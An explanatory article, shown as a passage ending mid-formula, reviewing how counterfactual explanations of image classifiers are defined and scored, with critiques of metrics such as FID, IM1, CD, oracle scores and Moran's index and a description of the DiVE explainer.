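# Benchmarks for Counterfactual Explanations of Image Classifiers

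## What a counterfactual explanation is, and why it is hard to grade

An image classifier is a computer model that assigns a label to a picture, such as "dog" or "not a dog". Most classifiers today are deep neural networks, and people cannot tell from their millions of learned parameters why a picture received one label and not another. A counterfactual explanation is a slightly changed version of the picture that the classifier labels differently. Comparing the two pictures should show what the decision depends on. A method that produces such pictures for a given classifier is called an explainer. Many explainers exist and their outputs often differ, so researchers have built benchmarks to decide which explains better.

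A developer might train a classifier to recognise dogs on a collection of photographs in which most of the dogs wear a collar. The classifier may learn the shape of a dog, the collar, or some mixture. The developer cannot tell which from its accuracy on new photographs from the same collection, because most of the dogs in those wear collars too. Accidents of this kind are common. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) lists a classifier that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture, another that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, and a third that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays from markers that differed between hospitals.

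Now suppose the developer gives an explainer a photograph of a terrier in a red collar. The explainer returns the same image without the collar, and the classifier labels it "not a dog". This counterfactual shows the developer that removing the collar changes the classifier's decision, which the accuracy figure could not show. A heatmap marks the regions that weighed most in a decision, so a bright patch over the terrier's neck would not show whether the collar or the fur mattered. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) gives a verbal example of a counterfactual, in which the classifier would have called a horse a zebra if the horse had had black and white stripes.

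### The standard formulation

Most explainers solve some version of one optimisation problem. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, write it as

$$\arg\min_{\tilde{x}} \; d(x,\tilde{x}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\tilde{x})<0 \;\text{ and }\; \tilde{x}\in\mathcal{M}.$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, which the classifier $f$ scores above zero, meaning "dog", and $\tilde{x}$ is the candidate counterfactual. The goal is to find the nearest realistic image that the classifier labels differently.

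The flip condition, $f(\tilde{x})<0$, requires only that the score change sign. Some researchers ask for more. Augustin and colleagues, for example, want the classifier to assign the new label with high probability.

The distance $d$ keeps the terrier recognisable as the same terrier. Without it, an explainer could return any photograph of a cat. This would flip the label but would not show which changes mattered to the classifier, since everything in the picture would have changed at once. The formula does not specify how to measure distance. One can add up the differences between pixels or compare more abstract descriptions of the two images, and this choice largely determines what kind of counterfactual the explainer returns.

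The remaining symbol, $\mathcal{M}$, stands for the data manifold, the set of images that could plausibly have come from the same source as the data. A 256 × 256 colour photograph is a list of 196,608 numbers. Nearly all such lists look like random noise, and photographs of dogs fill only a thin, curved sheet in the space of all such lists. Nobody can write down an equation for that sheet, so in practice researchers have to approximate it with a trained model.

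The idea goes back to a 2017 article by Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, who had loan applications in mind rather than photographs. Their version, as Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations on Robust Perceptual Geodesics*, restate it, folds the flip and the distance into a single sum:

$$\min_{\tilde{x}} \; r(x,\tilde{x}) + \lambda\,\ell\big(f(\tilde{x}),y'\big).$$

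The first term is again a distance. The second measures how far the classifier still is from giving the desired label $y'$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the first. If $\lambda$ is small, the search stays near the original image and may never flip the label. A large $\lambda$ produces the flip but lets the image drift further from the original. This version has no manifold term, which matters a great deal for images.

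### Why a search in raw pixels fails

If each of the 196,608 numbers runs from 0 to 1, the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record is 1/255. Shifting every number by that amount makes a change no viewer would notice, and the straight-line distance between the old image and the new one is $\sqrt{196{,}608}/255$, or about 1.7. If painting out the collar instead changes 2,000 pixels, with three colour values each, and each value changes by 0.5, the distance is $0.5\sqrt{6{,}000}$, or about 39. Adding up absolute differences gives 771 for the first change and 3,000 for the second, so the ratio is smaller but the first change is still the nearer one. If both changes flip the label, a search for the nearest flip will return the one no viewer would notice.

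The gradient of the classifier's score gives, for every pixel value, the direction of change that makes "dog" less likely. Many tiny changes in those directions add up to an adversarial example, an image that flips the prediction without any change a person can read. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) notes that such an image often fully meets the mathematical requirements for a counterfactual, which are that the prediction flips and the image stays close to the original. But it doesn't show a person whether a feature such as a collar affected the prediction.

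According to Zaher and colleagues, Wachter and co-authors accepted that adversarial examples are counterfactuals under another name, but proposed to distinguish them on two grounds: adversarial examples come from distance measures that favour small scattered changes, and they lie outside the "possible world" of real data. Browne and Swift replied in 2020 that neither ground is enough, and that only what the change means to a human viewer can distinguish the two. Zaher and colleagues agree that realism alone cannot, since adversarial examples also exist on the data manifold, but they hold that a distance built from the internal features of attack-resistant networks can.

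### Generators, latent spaces and the families of explainer

The usual remedy is to search through the inputs of an image generator instead of changing pixels directly. A generator is a model $g$ that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image $g(z)$, and the space of those lists is its latent space. The explainer finds a list that reproduces the terrier, then adjusts it, looking for a $z$ that makes $f(g(z))$ flip while $g(z)$ stays near $x$. Since every candidate comes from the generator, the search rarely produces static. This narrows the meaning of "realistic" to "something this generator can produce".

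Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues (2024), in *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, group explainers by the type of generator they use. One family follows the classifier's gradient through the latent space of a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress an image into a list of latent values and rebuild it. Another edits images with a generative adversarial network, which learns to make images that a second network cannot distinguish from real ones. Some of these explainers use the classifier to help train the generator, and Augustin and colleagues object that one prominent example needs a newly trained generator for every classifier. A third family uses diffusion models, which make an image by removing noise in many small steps. The explainer of Augustin and colleagues adds noise to the original up to the halfway point of the process and then removes it. At each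 step, the classifier's gradient moves the image toward the new label while a distance term keeps it close to the original. More recent explainers such as *LeapFactual* (2025) use flow matching, a method related to diffusion that learns a continuous path between simple noise and images.

A generator reduces the adversarial problem but does not remove it. Classifiers have small local irregularities even among realistic images, and Bender and colleagues warn that a search for the smallest change that flips the decision is likely to find one of these rather than the broad trend of the classifier's behaviour. Augustin and colleagues had the same problem with diffusion, where guidance from an ordinary classifier produced hardly any visible change. They therefore added a second classifier, trained to withstand adversarial examples, and followed its gradient, adjusting it when necessary to stay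 within 30 degrees of the gradient of the classifier under test. The resulting images are readable, but they partly reflect what the second classifier has learned, which is a drawback in an explanation of the first.

### What makes it a dog, and what the classifier goes by

An attribute is a describable property of an image that an explainer can change, such as the breed of the dog, the colour of the collar or the brightness of the photograph. A causal attribute determines the true label; for the dog classifier, this is the animal's anatomy. A correlated attribute, such as the collar, is associated with the label in the data but does not determine it. The association may exist because people put collars on dogs, or because a third factor produces both the attribute and the label, as when one photographer likes both dogs and parks. A classifier that relies on a correlated attribute has learned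 a spurious correlation. An independent attribute, such as brightness, has no relation to the label in the data.

All three terms describe the world and the photographs, not the classifier. A counterfactual explanation addresses only what the classifier uses to label a picture "dog", which may differ from what makes it a picture of a dog. Someone who confuses the two may mark an explainer down for removing the collar, because collars do not make dogs. But if the classifier relies on the collar, then the collar is the right answer, and an explainer that gave the terrier a cat's face instead would have missed the fault. Nor does a collection full of collars prove that the classifier uses them, since it may have learned anatomy well enough to ignore them. A badly trained classifier may also respond to brightness, even though brightness carries no information about dogs.

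To separate a change in the true label from a change in the classifier's output, an experiment needs a second source for the true label. This source is called an oracle, a reference classifier whose output the experimenter treats as the true label. The oracle still labels the terrier with the bare neck "dog", but the classifier under test does not, and the disagreement exposes the spurious correlation. If the terrier has been turned into a cat, both models change their label. That image is a trivial counterfactual, which is correct but doesn't help find a flaw. A careful person could serve as the oracle for a handful of images, but for thousands the oracle is normally another trained network, and its errors affect any score that depends on it.

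### Why grading is hard

On ordinary photographs, nobody knows the classifier's real reasons, so there is no correct answer to check an explanation against. *Unifying VXAI* (Dembinsky, Lucieri et al., 2025), a review of how researchers evaluate explanations, observes that a true reference would require knowledge of the model's internal reasoning, which is what the explanation should provide. When an explanation looks odd, a viewer therefore cannot tell whether the explainer is faulty or the classifier is flawed. If the explainer changes the lawn around a terrier, the classifier may really rely on grass. A sensible-looking explanation is no more reliable, because an explainer that always changes the animal's face will look sensible even when the classifier relies on the collar.

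One advantage of a counterfactual over a heatmap is that anyone can run the classifier on the new picture and confirm that the label flips. But confirming the flip doesn't show which of the differences between the two pictures caused it. If the collar is gone and the lawn is also slightly darker, either change may be responsible, or the flip may require both. One way to deal with this lack of ground truth is to construct the data. *Explaining Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Velazquez et al., 2023) uses synthetic images that are completely described by a list of attributes, so no unrecorded difference can interfere. The experimenter then knows everything about the images, but still has to learn about the classifier by testing it.

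The properties that people want from a counterfactual can also conflict. Bender and colleagues show how closeness conflicts with readability, using a face on the border between "smiling" and "serious". The smallest change that flips the classifier's decision is a faint combination of changes to unrelated pixels, but a viewer would learn more from a larger, decisive change to the mouth alone. Image quality can also conflict with showing what the classifier relies on. They argue that a rough picture that clearly reveals the feature in use is worth more than a polished one that does not. That ranking is a judgement about what the explanation is for, and scoring realism heavily in a benchmark implies the opposite ranking, whether or not the designers intended it. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) still describes the requirements for a good counterfactual as under investigation.

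Different measures of the same property do not always agree either. Kareem, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Does Target Class Matter?*, reran five explainers on handwritten digits and small colour photographs, and no explainer came first on every criterion. They also compared several measures of plausibility, which is how much a counterfactual resembles real data. One measure used how well a network trained on each class could rebuild the image, and another used the image's distance from training examples of the new class. The rank correlation between these two was 0.014 on the digits and −0.066 on the photographs, so an image's rank on one gives practically no information about its rank on the other.

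It can also be hard to tell whether the search or the generator caused a flaw in the image. If the counterfactual terrier has a bare neck and a smeared background, the search may have made unnecessary changes, or the generator may be unable to draw that background. Zeng, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *CLEAR* that a variational autoencoder can alter regions that should stay the same just by rebuilding the image, and a distance score will count that alteration against the explainer. The latent space can cause a subtler version of this fault. *LeapFactual* argues that if a generator has mixed the features that bear on the label with everything else, any adjustment to the latent code inevitably changes both. The lawn then changes along with the collar, even if the search was meant only to change the classifier's prediction.

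Explainers also fail in different ways, and a given score may detect one kind of failure but miss another. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) compares several explainers on photographs of faces. Two of them flipped the classifier's prediction for most images through faint, low-contrast changes, so they scored low on resisting adversarial examples. Another flipped predictions reliably, but often by adding masks and textures that no real face has, and the same score did not penalise it. The paper proposes a competing explainer, so its choice of examples deserves some caution, but the limitation it describes is a property of the score.

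Finally, one image may have several correct explanations. In experiments by Bender and colleagues, a classifier for blond hair changed its output when the explainer darkened the hair, and also when the explainer altered features that distinguish men from women. Both explanations are correct, but a grader who uses only one as the reference will fail an explainer that returns the other. Rewarding explainers for the number of counterfactuals they return is also a problem, because slightly different shades of dark hair would count as separate discoveries. Kirilenko and colleagues add that a long list of alternatives can overwhelm the user.

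The number of legitimate questions grows again when there are more than two labels, because "why not a cat?" and "why not a wolf?" call for different pictures. This can have a large effect on scores. Kareem and colleagues tested one explainer on the digits by asking for every possible new label in turn. It succeeded in 27% of attempts, but it succeeded at least once for 79% of the images.

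## Scores on face photographs, and studies that tested the scores

Because there is no correct answer to check against, researchers who propose a new explainer usually measure the images it produces. Most use CelebA, a collection of more than 200,000 photographs of celebrities, each with yes-or-no annotations for 40 attributes, such as smiling, wearing lipstick and being attractive. CelebA-HQ is a sharper version of part of the collection, with the same attributes. The researchers take a classifier for one attribute, usually smile, age or gender, use several explainers to change the images so that its decisions flip, and report a set of scores for each explainer.

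The scores have changed over the years, but the tests still use faces. *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations With Diverse Valuable Explanations* (Rodriguez, 2021) reported the realism of the images, their closeness in latent space, whether a face-recognition system still recognised the person, and how many facial attributes had changed. *Simple Localized Counterfactuals* (Carlyn, 2026) tests an explainer on turning young faces old and smiling faces serious.

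### The usual scores

*Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses seven scores. The flip rate is the share of attempted counterfactuals that change the classifier's prediction. Adversarial flips also count.

COUT, short for "counterfactual transition", also concerns the prediction. The experimenter turns the original into the counterfactual step by step and records the classifier's confidence in the old and new labels at each step. The score runs from −1 to 1. It is high if the classifier becomes more confident in the new label early on, and negative if it remains more confident in the old label for most of the steps. An explainer can therefore flip the label of nearly every image and still have a negative COUT, if the labels flip only after almost all of the changes have been made.

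Two scores measure how close the counterfactual stays to the original. LPIPS, a distance fitted to human judgements of similarity, compares the features that a trained network finds in each patch of the two images. Lower values are better. S3 is the cosine similarity between the two images' feature vectors from SimSiam, a network trained without labels. The best possible value is 1.

Qiao and colleagues describe CD, or "correlation difference", as the average number of attributes that a counterfactual unintentionally alters, not counting the attribute the classifier is meant to predict. Another network has to predict the attributes of the counterfactuals because nobody labels them by hand. CD counts every such alteration as a fault, so if a smile classifier relies on lipstick, a counterfactual that removes the lipstick can get a worse CD even though it explains the classifier correctly.

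The remaining two scores measure realism. The Fréchet Inception distance, or FID, compares the whole set of counterfactuals with the whole set of originals. A network called Inception V3 turns every image into a list of numbers, and the experimenter computes the mean $\mu$ and the covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of those lists for each set:

$$\text{FID} = \lVert\mu_1-\mu_2\rVert_2^2 + \text{tr}\big(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2\sqrt{\Sigma_1\Sigma_2}\big).$$

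A low FID means the two sets have a similar average and spread. FID does not compare a counterfactual with its own original. Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) point out in *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals* that an explainer could therefore score well by returning realistic pictures unrelated to the inputs.

FID scores are also misleadingly good because a counterfactual shares most of its pixels with its original. Split FID (sFID) removes this overlap by dividing the faces into two halves and comparing the counterfactuals from one half with the originals from the other. The final score is the average over ten repetitions.

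An explainer that returned every photograph unchanged would get perfect LPIPS, S3, CD and FID scores and a nearly perfect sFID, and only its flip rate and COUT would be bad.

### CECAS and its scores

CECAS, the explainer that Qiao and colleagues propose, starts from an adversarial attack. It changes the photograph in many small steps, each in a direction that makes the new label more likely, and no pixel may move beyond a fixed limit. At every step a diffusion model adds noise to the image and removes it again before the classifier sees it, which filters out the meaningless static that an ordinary attack produces. The full objective has two terms:

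$$\arg\min_{x'} \; L\big(F(x'),y'\big) + \alpha\,L_S(z,z').$$

Here $x'$ is the counterfactual, $y'$ is the new label, and $F$ is the classifier together with the diffusion filter. The first term is small when $F$ assigns the new label. The second penalises changes to correlated attributes, which Qiao and colleagues call spurious factors. To find these factors, they train a variational autoencoder to split the classifier's internal features into a causal part and a spurious part. They then train an auxiliary classifier to predict the label from the spurious part alone, and $z$ and $z'$ are its outputs for the original and the counterfactual. The weight $\alpha$ sets the penalty's strength.

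In its last stage, CECAS runs a separate attack that penalizes total pixel change, to find which regions need to change. It then restores the rest of the face from the original photograph.

The split assumes that causal and spurious factors are independent, which seems inconsistent with the problem it is supposed to solve. In the dog photographs, the collar misleads the classifier because collars and dogs appear together.

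Qiao and colleagues compare CECAS with four earlier explainers. For two of them, DiVE and STEEX, they copy published figures, which are almost all FID values. The real contest is with DiME and ACE, two diffusion-based explainers by Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie. These are the results for the smile classifier on CelebA:

| Score | Better if | DiME | ACE | CECAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | higher | 97.60% | 99.05% | 99.65% |
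| COUT | higher | −0.0451 | 0.6547 | 0.7943 |
| LPIPS | lower | 0.0896 | 0.0273 | 0.0299 |
| S3 | higher | 0.9158 | 0.9822 | 0.9819 |
| CD | lower | 1.99 | 2.05 | 2.29 |
| FID | lower | 12.3 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| sFID | lower | 25.48 | 26.38 | 25.70 |

CECAS has the best flip rate, COUT and FID, ACE has the best LPIPS and S3, and DiME has the best CD and sFID. Some gaps are tiny. ACE beats CECAS on S3 by 0.0003, and Qiao and colleagues omit the standard deviations, which they call negligible. CECAS has the worst CD of the three on this task, even though it is designed to leave unrelated attributes alone.

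It does better for gender on CelebA, where it has the best CD, at 4.53 against 4.91 for DiME and 5.44 for ACE. On CelebA-HQ it leads on all seven scores for smile, but not for age or gender. The closeness scores mean little by themselves. For gender on CelebA-HQ, ACE had the best LPIPS and S3 even though it changed the classifier's prediction for only 26.75% of the faces.

Qiao and colleagues also varied $\alpha$ on the CelebA smile task. As the penalty on spurious factors rose, the flip rate and COUT both fell steadily. They conclude that many of the flips at low $\alpha$ came from spurious shortcuts. If that is right, the classifier relies on those shortcuts, and a high $\alpha$ hides them from the user. Qiao and colleagues accept that a classifier may rely on spurious factors, but they argue that changing such factors seldom gives a meaningful or actionable explanation. Their argument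 is reasonable if the user wants to know what to change in the real world, but a developer who suspects that the classifier has learned collars instead of dogs needs to see the spurious factors.

CelebA itself contains an example. Stefanowski (2026), in *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data*, reports that neckties correlate with gender in these photographs, and that the face classifiers his group tested consistently misclassified people in neckties as not smiling. An explainer would get a better CD by never altering neckties, but it would then miss this fault.

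The same doubt applies to artefacts. When ACE made women look older, it sometimes painted dark patches on their chins. Qiao and colleagues treat the patches as errors and trace them to the correlation between beards and age among the men. But if the classifier had learned that correlation, a dark chin would be part of a correct explanation. None of the seven scores distinguishes such an explanation from an error.

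They also asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that handles images and text, to grade the counterfactuals from 1 to 10 on validity, sparsity, proximity and realism. CECAS had the highest average on seven of eight sets of images. On CelebA smiles it got 8.24, against 8.14 for ACE and 7.49 for DiME. For validity, however, they told GPT-4o to judge whether the person now convincingly smiled or had convincingly stopped smiling. This criterion concerns the true label, so the validity part of the grade favours trivial counterfactuals.

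### What the annotations leave out

Velazquez and co-authors object to CelebA because its 40 attributes leave out features of the photographs such as lighting, contrast and objects that hide part of the face. They also object that some attributes, such as "Attractive", are subjective.

Suppose smiling celebrities tend to stand in brighter light, and a smile classifier has learned this. A correct counterfactual would darken the photograph and leave the mouth alone. No annotation records the lighting, so CD cannot count the change, and an experimenter who looked only at the attributes would find no reason for the flip. A distance that adds up pixel differences would be worse, because it would penalise the correct counterfactual for changing every pixel. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (2025) warns that the same problem arises inside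 explainers, because a penalty that favours sparse changes makes it impossible to find a counterfactual that alters a global feature such as lighting.

An "Attractive" label records an annotator's taste. A network trained on such labels learns that taste, and there is no objective way to check whether a counterfactual has changed the attribute. A benchmark could drop the subjective attributes. Unlabeled attributes are harder to deal with, because no list of labels covers everything visible in a photograph.

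### Which scores tell good counterfactuals from bad

Hvilshøj and colleagues reversed the usual experiment by using explainers to compare scores. They chose three whose images differ in a predictable way. The pixel explainer follows the formula of Wachter and colleagues and searches directly in the pixels, so its changes are small and look adversarial. The prototype explainer, by Van Looveren and Klaise, also searches in the pixels but steers toward a typical example of the new class. Its images looked hardly more realistic than the pixel explainer's. The invertible explainer uses a single network to both classify and generate images, and it makes larger, more readable changes. A useful score should rate its images above those of the other two.

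This design has some weaknesses. The invertible explainer is the researchers' own earlier work, and on most of the images they judged by eye which counterfactuals were good. The invertible explainer also explained a different network from the one the other two explained. Hvilshøj and colleagues acknowledge that some of the differences may come from the networks, and say they wanted to test the scores, not to find the best explainer.

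Besides the flip rate and FID, they tested three scores that the CECAS comparison does not use. The elastic net distance adds the sum of absolute pixel differences to the straight-line distance. IM1 compares how well two autoencoders rebuild the image. For a counterfactual $c$ that is meant to move from class $p$ to class $q$,

$$\text{IM1}(c)=\frac{\lVert c-AE_q(c)\rVert_2^2}{\lVert c-AE_p(c)\rVert_2^2+\epsilon},$$

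where $AE_q$ has seen only images of the new class, $AE_p$ has seen only images of the old class, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. A low value means that the network for the new class rebuilds the image better. IM2 takes the version rebuilt by $AE_q$ and the version rebuilt by an autoencoder trained on all classes, measures the difference between them, and divides it by the sum of the image's pixel values. Low is again supposed to be good.

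The simplest of the three datasets that Hvilshøj and colleagues used was FakeMNIST, which consists of handwritten digits with random labels. A few coloured pixels in the top left corner encode each image's label. The digit is irrelevant, so a good counterfactual should change only the corner. The invertible explainer did this, and it ranked first on every score. Its FID was 0.12, against 252.5 for the pixel explainer and 309.95 for the prototype explainer. Hvilshøj and colleagues computed FID with a smaller network than the usual Inception V3 because their images were small.

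On MNIST, the ordinary collection of handwritten digits, some of the scores were misleading. The pixel explainer had a better elastic net distance than the invertible explainer, 16 against 99. In one example, where both explainers had to turn a seven into a nine, the image that still looked like a seven scored about ten times better than the one that looked like a nine. The pixel explainer also had the better FID, 50 against 91, although a person could more easily recognise the new digit in the invertible explainer's images. IM1 and IM2 ranked the explainers correctly on average but were unreliable on single images. An almost black picture got a better IM2 score than a legible eight, presumably because an image with little in it is easy to rebuild.

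IM2 also depends on the scale of the pixel values. Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same counterfactuals with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 and again with values from 0 to 1, training new autoencoders for each scale. The invertible explainer's IM2, multiplied by 100, was 0.17 on the first scale and 1.47 on the second. The prototype explainer's was 0.53 on the first scale, so a reader who compared that with the invertible explainer's 1.47 from another paper would rank the two in the wrong order. Two published papers use different scales, and their IM2 values differ by about a factor of ten.

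The most complex images were CelebA-HQ faces, with a classifier for makeup. IM1 and IM2 hardly separated the explainers. IM1 was 0.98 for the pixel explainer, 0.99 for the prototype explainer and 1.03 for the invertible one, so the wrong images scored slightly better. The elastic net distance still gave the best scores to the smallest changes. FID ranked the explainers correctly, with 98 for the invertible explainer against 206 and 484 for the other two. FID had failed on digits but worked on faces, and IM1 did the opposite, so success on a simple dataset is poor evidence that a score will work on a harder one.

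To deal with adversarial changes, Hvilshøj and colleagues propose two new scores, both of which use additional classifiers. They assume that a tiny adversarial change usually fools only the network for which the explainer made it. The Label Variation Score takes a separate classifier $o_l$ for each annotated label $l$ and measures how far its output moves:

$$\text{LVS}_l=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} d_{JS}\big[o_l(x)\,\Vert\,o_l(cf(x))\big].$$

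Here $cf(x)$ is the counterfactual for image $x$, $X$ is the set of test images, and $d_{JS}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. A counterfactual that adds makeup should have a high value for makeup, possibly a high value for lipstick, and a low value for smiling. On CelebA-HQ the invertible explainer came closest to this pattern. The prototype explainer's changes affected all the labels less, as one would expect of adversarial examples.

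Unlike CD, the Label Variation Score lets a person decide which labels may change together. It needs images with several labels, and Hvilshøj and colleagues chose four extra labels for their test, including "attractive". Like CD, the score cannot detect changes in lighting.

For images with only one label each, they propose the oracle score, the share of counterfactuals on which a second classifier agrees with the classifier under test. They recommend reporting FID together with the Label Variation Score, or with the oracle score where necessary. They consider pixel distance useful only for comparing explainers that do equally well on both measures.

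The oracle score is only partly robust to adversarial changes. On CelebA-HQ, the invertible explainer scored 90% and the pixel explainer scored 83%, so most of the small changes also fooled the second network. On MNIST, the pixel explainer's score fell from 73% to 48% when the researchers changed the pixel scale and retrained the networks, even though the counterfactuals were the same.

The oracle score also conflicts with the search for spurious correlations. If removing a terrier's collar changes the classifier's label, a good oracle will still label the dog a terrier, so the score counts that explanation as a failure, while an explanation that turns the terrier into a cat passes. An oracle trained on the same photographs might have learned to rely on the collar too, and the terrier without its collar would then pass only because both networks had the same fault. The oracle score therefore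 filters out adversarial examples but favours trivial counterfactuals.

### Changing the target class

A smile classifier has two labels, so its prediction can be flipped in only one way. With ten labels, each image has nine possible targets. Hvilshøj and colleagues picked one at random, while Kareem and colleagues requested counterfactuals for all nine. Kareem and colleagues used digits from MNIST and colour photographs from CIFAR-10, which also has ten classes. They ran the five explainers on nine network designs in total, with 100 images for each target.

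The ranking depends on whether a benchmark sets the target label or lets each explainer take the easiest one. On CIFAR-10, the prototype explainer of Van Looveren and Klaise succeeded in 66% of all attempts, the lowest figure of the five, but it reached at least one target for every image, which tied it for first place. On MNIST, C-Min-Edit had the highest success rate over all attempts, at 69%, but only the prototype explainer reached at least one target for every image.

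Some pairs of digits are much harder than others. PIECE, the explainer with the lowest success rate on the digits, turned a four into a nine 57% of the time and a seven into a six only 9% of the time. Some of these attempts failed because they ran out of time, and excluding them raises the figures to 78% and 17%. Kareem and colleagues also mention search spaces that are too narrow and errors in the published code as possible causes of failure.

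Their comparison also has a flaw, because some of the differences between explainers may come from the networks. Two of the explainers run in one programming framework and three in another, so the researchers had to train most of the networks twice. The two versions had similar accuracy in most cases, but for two of the CIFAR-10 networks it differed by 4.3 and 5.3 percentage points.

Kareem and colleagues also propose a new test of plausibility that needs neither training images nor a generator. It uses Moran's index, a statistic from 1948 that geographers use to measure whether neighbouring places have similar values. For an image with $n$ pixels,

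$$I=\frac{n}{W}\cdot\frac{\sum_i\sum_j w_{ij}(x_i-\bar{x})(x_j-\bar{x})}{\sum_i (x_i-\bar{x})^2}.$$

Here $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ and $\bar{x}$ is the average over the image. The weight $w_{ij}$ is 1 if pixel $j$ is one of the eight pixels around pixel $i$ and 0 otherwise, and $W$ is the sum of all the weights. The product of two neighbours' differences from the average is positive and raises the index if both are brighter or both are darker than average, and it lowers the index if one is brighter and the other darker. An image with large smooth areas has an index near 1, and random static has an index near 0. A chessboard of single-pixel squares also has an index near 0, because each pixel has the same colour as its four diagonal neighbours and the opposite colour to the other four.

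In one example, the explainers had to turn a seven into a three. The original image had an index of 0.723, and three of the counterfactuals had values between 0.685 and 0.728. The prototype explainer's image had 0.451, mainly because of a chessboard pattern in one corner. Its images averaged 0.50 on both MNIST and CIFAR-10, while the other four explainers averaged 0.68 to 0.70 on MNIST and 0.82 to 0.87 on CIFAR-10. The prototype explainer's images also varied a great deal, with standard deviations of 0.23 and 0.31 respectively, so not all of them had a low index.

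IM1 gives the opposite result, with the prototype explainer ranked first on both collections. It scores 1.08 on the digits, against 1.60 or more for the others. Van Looveren and Klaise introduced IM1 in the same paper as the prototype explainer, whose objective includes an autoencoder term. That term gives the explainer an advantage on IM1, which is computed from the errors of two autoencoders.

Moran's index correlates only weakly with the measure based on distance from training examples of the new class. The rank correlation was 0.262 on the digits and 0.17 on the photographs, so one measure accounts for about 7% and 3% of the variation in the ranks of the other. Kareem and colleagues found that even this correlation came largely from the prototype explainer, whose images form a separate cluster. Both correlations are statistically significant, but with 22,877 and 12,353 counterfactuals,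 even very weak correlations can be. On the digits, the near-zero correlation between IM1 and the distance measure had a p-value of 0.037.

The index measures only how smooth an image is, so it can be high for a picture that looks nothing like the new class. It also barely changes when an explainer alters an image very slightly. Kareem and colleagues suspect that their pixel explainer scored well on the digits because its counterfactuals were so close to the originals that they had nearly the same index. They recommend using the index alongside other measures to filter out certain kinds of implausible image, and the evidence for that limited use is good.

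### Choosing among scores that conflict

Stefanowski notes that no clear guidelines exist for choosing a measure of counterfactuals, apart from checking that the prediction flips. Researchers often write the properties they care about into an explainer's objective, then report that the explainer beats older ones on selected measures. Since several of the properties conflict, a new explainer can nearly always beat older ones on at least one measure.

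Stefanowski, with Stępka and Lango, proposed a procedure that chooses among counterfactuals from several explainers, so that no one has to pick a single explainer in advance. The procedure scores all the counterfactuals for an input on several criteria. It then discards each one that is dominated, meaning that another is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. The remaining counterfactuals form the Pareto front. If there are only a few, the user can look at all of them. Otherwise the procedure selects the one closest to a hypothetical counterfactual with the best value on every criterion. Stefanowski reports that over several datasets the selected counterfactuals were competitive with those of the best single explainer.

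By the same reasoning, DiME, ACE and CECAS are all on the front in the CelebA smile table, because none of them dominates another. On CelebA-HQ smiles, CECAS dominates the other two. For gender on CelebA-HQ, however, ACE stays on the front despite flipping only 26.75% of the faces, because no other explainer has a better LPIPS. An explainer that returned every photograph unchanged would also stay on the front, so dominance is useful only after the experimenter has set a minimum flip rate.

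Choosing the point nearest the ideal produces a single winner without asking the user for weights, but the choice of which scores to include has the same effect as weighting them. If one rescales each score in the smile table so that the best of the three explainers gets 0 and the worst gets 1, CECAS lies 1.03 from the ideal point, ACE 1.07 and DiME 2.24. Dropping sFID makes ACE the winner, at 0.39 against 1.00 for CECAS, while dropping only CD widens CECAS's lead, at 0.25 against 1.06 for ACE.

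## DiVE: the first test for trivial counterfactuals

An explainer can usually flip a smile classifier's label by changing the smile. Rodriguez and co-authors argued in 2021 that a developer learns little from this, because everyone expects a smile classifier to respond to smiles. If the classifier has wrongly labelled a smiling person "not smiling", broadening the smile does not explain the mistake, but removing the person's sunglasses might. If changing the skin colour flips the label, the developer has found a racial bias.

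Rodriguez and co-authors called a counterfactual trivial if it only strengthens or weakens the attribute that the classifier is meant to predict. Two earlier explainers, xGEM and Progressive Exaggeration, tended to produce such counterfactuals. The researchers therefore built DiVE ("Diverse Valuable Explanations"), an explainer that looks for other changes, and designed a test of how often an explainer finds them.

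### From one photograph to several counterfactuals

DiVE searches the latent space of a variational autoencoder, which represents each face as 128 numbers. Ideally, this space is disentangled, meaning that each number controls one describable property, such as hair colour or the width of the smile. To encourage this, Rodriguez and co-authors used the β-TCVAE, a variant whose training penalises statistical dependence between the numbers. The autoencoder needs no attribute labels and can be trained on different photographs from the classifier.

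The DiVE paper concedes that no training method is guaranteed to recover the real factors behind a set of images. The difficulty is greatest for correlated attributes, which DiVE is supposed to expose. If smiling people in the photographs usually wear lipstick, the penalty on dependence between the latent numbers encourages the autoencoder to store both attributes in one number, and the search then cannot change the lipstick without also changing the smile.

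For a photograph $x$ with latent description $z$, DiVE produces $n$ counterfactuals at once. It adds a different perturbation $\epsilon_i$ to $z$ for each of them and decodes the result into an image $\tilde{x}_i$. It then adjusts the perturbations, in at most 20 steps, to minimise

$$\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{CF}}(\tilde{x}_i) + \lambda\sum_i \mathcal{L}_{\text{prox}}(\tilde{x}_i,\epsilon_i) + \alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{div}}(\epsilon_1,\dots,\epsilon_n),$$

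where $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ are weights. The counterfactual loss flips the prediction:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CF}} = -\big[\tilde{y}\log f(\tilde{x}_i) + (1-\tilde{y})\log(1-f(\tilde{x}_i))\big].$$

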